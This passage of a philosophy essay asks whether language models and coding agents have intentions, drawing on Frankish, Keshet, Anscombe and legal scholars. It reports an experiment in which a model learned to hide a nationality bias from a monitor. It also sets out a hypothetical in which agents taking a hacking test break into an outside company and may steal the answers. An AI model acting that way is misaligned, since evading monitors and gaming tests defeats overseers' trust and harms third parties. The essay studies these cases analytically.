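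They suggest two replies. One is that every conversation creates a new agent with its own desires, so an agent playing chess has no interest in the poetry that the same model wrote yesterday. The other is that the model has one stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it does not always say what it believes. The second reply makes the goal so general that it explains very little. "It is pleasing the user" fits the poem, the chess move and the repaired program equally well, much as "I'm writing a paper" fits any paragraph. The first reply is more promising and suits a coherence theorist, who already looks for intentions in particular stretches of activity.

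Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, thinks that chatbots have a great many beliefs but only one basic desire. He shares Dennett's interpretationism. He asked ChatGPT a series of questions about the novelist Balzac, including where someone should go to visit the town where Balzac was married. To predict its answers, he argues, one had to ascribe to it the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. (In another trial, it said Paris.)

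Desires are different, in Frankish's view, because when we take the intentional stance, we ascribe the desires a system ought to have given its needs. A chatbot has no needs, so it gains nothing by informing or comforting people. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we can explain just by supposing that it wants to play chess. A chatbot wants to play the "chat game", in which the player must produce replies that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. It therefore never really advises or warns anybody, because it is only making moves in the game.

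Frankish puts this in terms of a desire, but we can explain it just as well by a wider action and say that the chatbot is writing "Berdychiv" because it is playing the chat game. He argues that we shouldn't say the same of people, because their words are connected with a vast amount of other behaviour, and we need a wider range of desires to make sense of all of it.

That argument is weaker for agents that use tools. If a coding agent writes that it will repair the login page, then edits the right file, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, its words are connected with many of its other actions. Frankish could reply that the agent's commands are text too, and that it is playing a larger game. But if winning that game requires a working login page, playing it is not much different from trying to repair the page. The agent's lack of needs does not settle the matter either, since a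 chess computer has none and Frankish still allows that it has a desire to play chess.

### Sampling and choosing

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one, often partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variety has nothing to do with choice. Someone who chooses a course of action is its author and can answer for it, but a random draw makes a result unpredictable without giving it an author.

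This is part of a larger argument that language models cannot be morally responsible. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. To do that, its thoughts must have meaning *for it*, and it must be able to recognise its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading means something only to the people who use it, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. He also applies the argument to models that write out their reasoning. They may compare several solutions and select one, but he thinks they do so by likelihood or a scoring rule, without seeing anything as a reason.

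He is surely right that randomness is not choice, but the random draw is an odd place to look for a choice. If a model gives one move a probability of 99%, whatever favoured that move happened before the draw. Programmers can also remove the randomness by having the model always take the most probable token, and this would not help settle whether the model chooses.

The rest of the argument relies on the claim that the model operates only statistically. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, that is all it does. Keshet could reply that he is describing how the model works, not just how developers trained it. But a description of a brain as cells that fire when their inputs are strong enough would not mention reasons either.

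Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, language models could still have intentions. Wittgenstein's cat shows an intention when it stalks a bird, though nobody thinks the cat is responsible for doing so.

### Asking an agent "Why?"

A coding agent can take part in Anscombe's questioning quite well. If we ask why it is opening a file, it may answer that it is looking for the code that checks passwords. If we then ask why it is looking for that code, it may say that it is repairing the login page. These answers form the same sort of series as the answers of the man at the pump, and we can find the answer to "How?" in the plan the agent wrote earlier.

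Anscombe required people who act intentionally to know what they are doing without observing themselves, which she called practical knowledge. When a language-model agent is asked why it opened a file, its input usually includes a record of what it has done so far. It can work out a sensible explanation from that record, as an onlooker would. One way to check is to give the same record to a different model and ask it the same question. If the second model answers equally well, the agent's answer may still be true, but it is no evidence of practical knowledge.

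A fluent answer may also have little to do with what produced the action. On Frankish's view, it is just another good move in the chat game. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an experiment in which stated reasons differed from actual influences. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of the model decided on each application from the summary. The training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. A summary could therefore give reasons for rejecting an applicant without mentioning nationality, which explained the difference in treatment.

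Smith and colleagues think the model may have acquired a reflex of describing some nationalities more harshly, rather than an intention to hide its bias from the monitor. They consider this more likely because the training was so narrow. They draw on a classification of deception in animals. An opossum that plays dead is responding by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. To distinguish the dog from the poker player, we have to vary the circumstances. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, it has probably just learned a habit.

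Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that ascribing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that the evidence may not settle which ones to ascribe. They compare models with animals, and several of their examples suggest that models could be harder to interpret because they present two difficulties that a dog at the door does not. Language models readily play roles, so when a prompt sets up a story that encourages deception, it is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or following an instruction to play a deceiver. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be lying or may now believe something different.

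Language models are easier to study than animals in some respects. An experimenter can rerun a model from the same point with one sentence changed and record every activation, neither of which is possible with a dog. So we can test much more of what a model *would* do, but we are less sure how to describe its behaviour.

### The scorer or the answers

Suppose a large group of agents are taking a test of hacking ability, and they break into an outside company's computers, which nobody asked them to do. They send one another messages while they work.

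The agents may be trying to understand how the test's scorer works, though another obvious explanation is that they are cheating by stealing the answers.

The break-in alone can't show which goal the agents had, because it could be a step towards either. An investigator would also have to look at the agents' messages and at what they did afterwards. An agent that wanted only the answers would be finished once it had them, but one that wanted to understand the scorer would still have reason to find out what it rewards and tell the other agents. Messages that agents exchange during the work are also more useful than replies to an investigator's questions, because other agents may act on them, which makes them part of the conduct that needs explaining, and because they are less likely to be explanations invented afterwards. But agents that read one another's messages are not independent sources,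 so hundreds of them giving the same reason would be much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent reports.

A coherence theorist can be fairly content with this. The break-in could be part of trying to understand the scorer or part of stealing the answers, and what the agents did and wrote around it would be evidence of which. But the agents may want to understand the scorer in order to get a high score, which is also a reason to steal the answers. Deciding between the two goals answers only one of the "Why?" questions in Anscombe's series.

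### What the law means by intent

Courts may have to deal with such agents before philosophers agree about them. Gervais and Nay argue that courts can do so because legal intent has never simply meant a person's state of mind. In contract law, intent distinguishes binding agreements from mere talk. In one well-known American case, a man claimed that he had signed the sale of his farm as a joke, but the court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent. Since a company has no mind, they attribute an employee's state of mind to it.

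The legal concept also differs from the philosophers' in how it treats foreseen harm. Anscombe and Bratman distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. In American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, a person can count as intending harm if they knew with substantial certainty that it would result. The man at the pump who only wants his pay could therefore count as intending to harm the household, though Anscombe says he does not poison it intentionally.

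Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional. Two concern its behaviour, namely whether it acts on its own initiative and whether it keeps to a goal despite obstacles. The other three, which have little to do with the agent's purpose, are whether its design leads people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain how it came to act as it did, and whether it operates in a risky setting, such as healthcare or a service used by children. If nobody can explain what a system did, that counts in favour of attributing an intention because victims might otherwise be unable to prove anything against the people responsible, but it is hardly evidence that the system had one.

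The responsibility would fall on those people, since Gervais and Nay do not want the law to treat AI systems as persons. The same conduct may also count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. American statutes on electronic contracts already work in a similar way. A company can be bound by a deal its software made without anyone reviewing it, because the company's decision to use the software for that purpose supplies the necessary intent.
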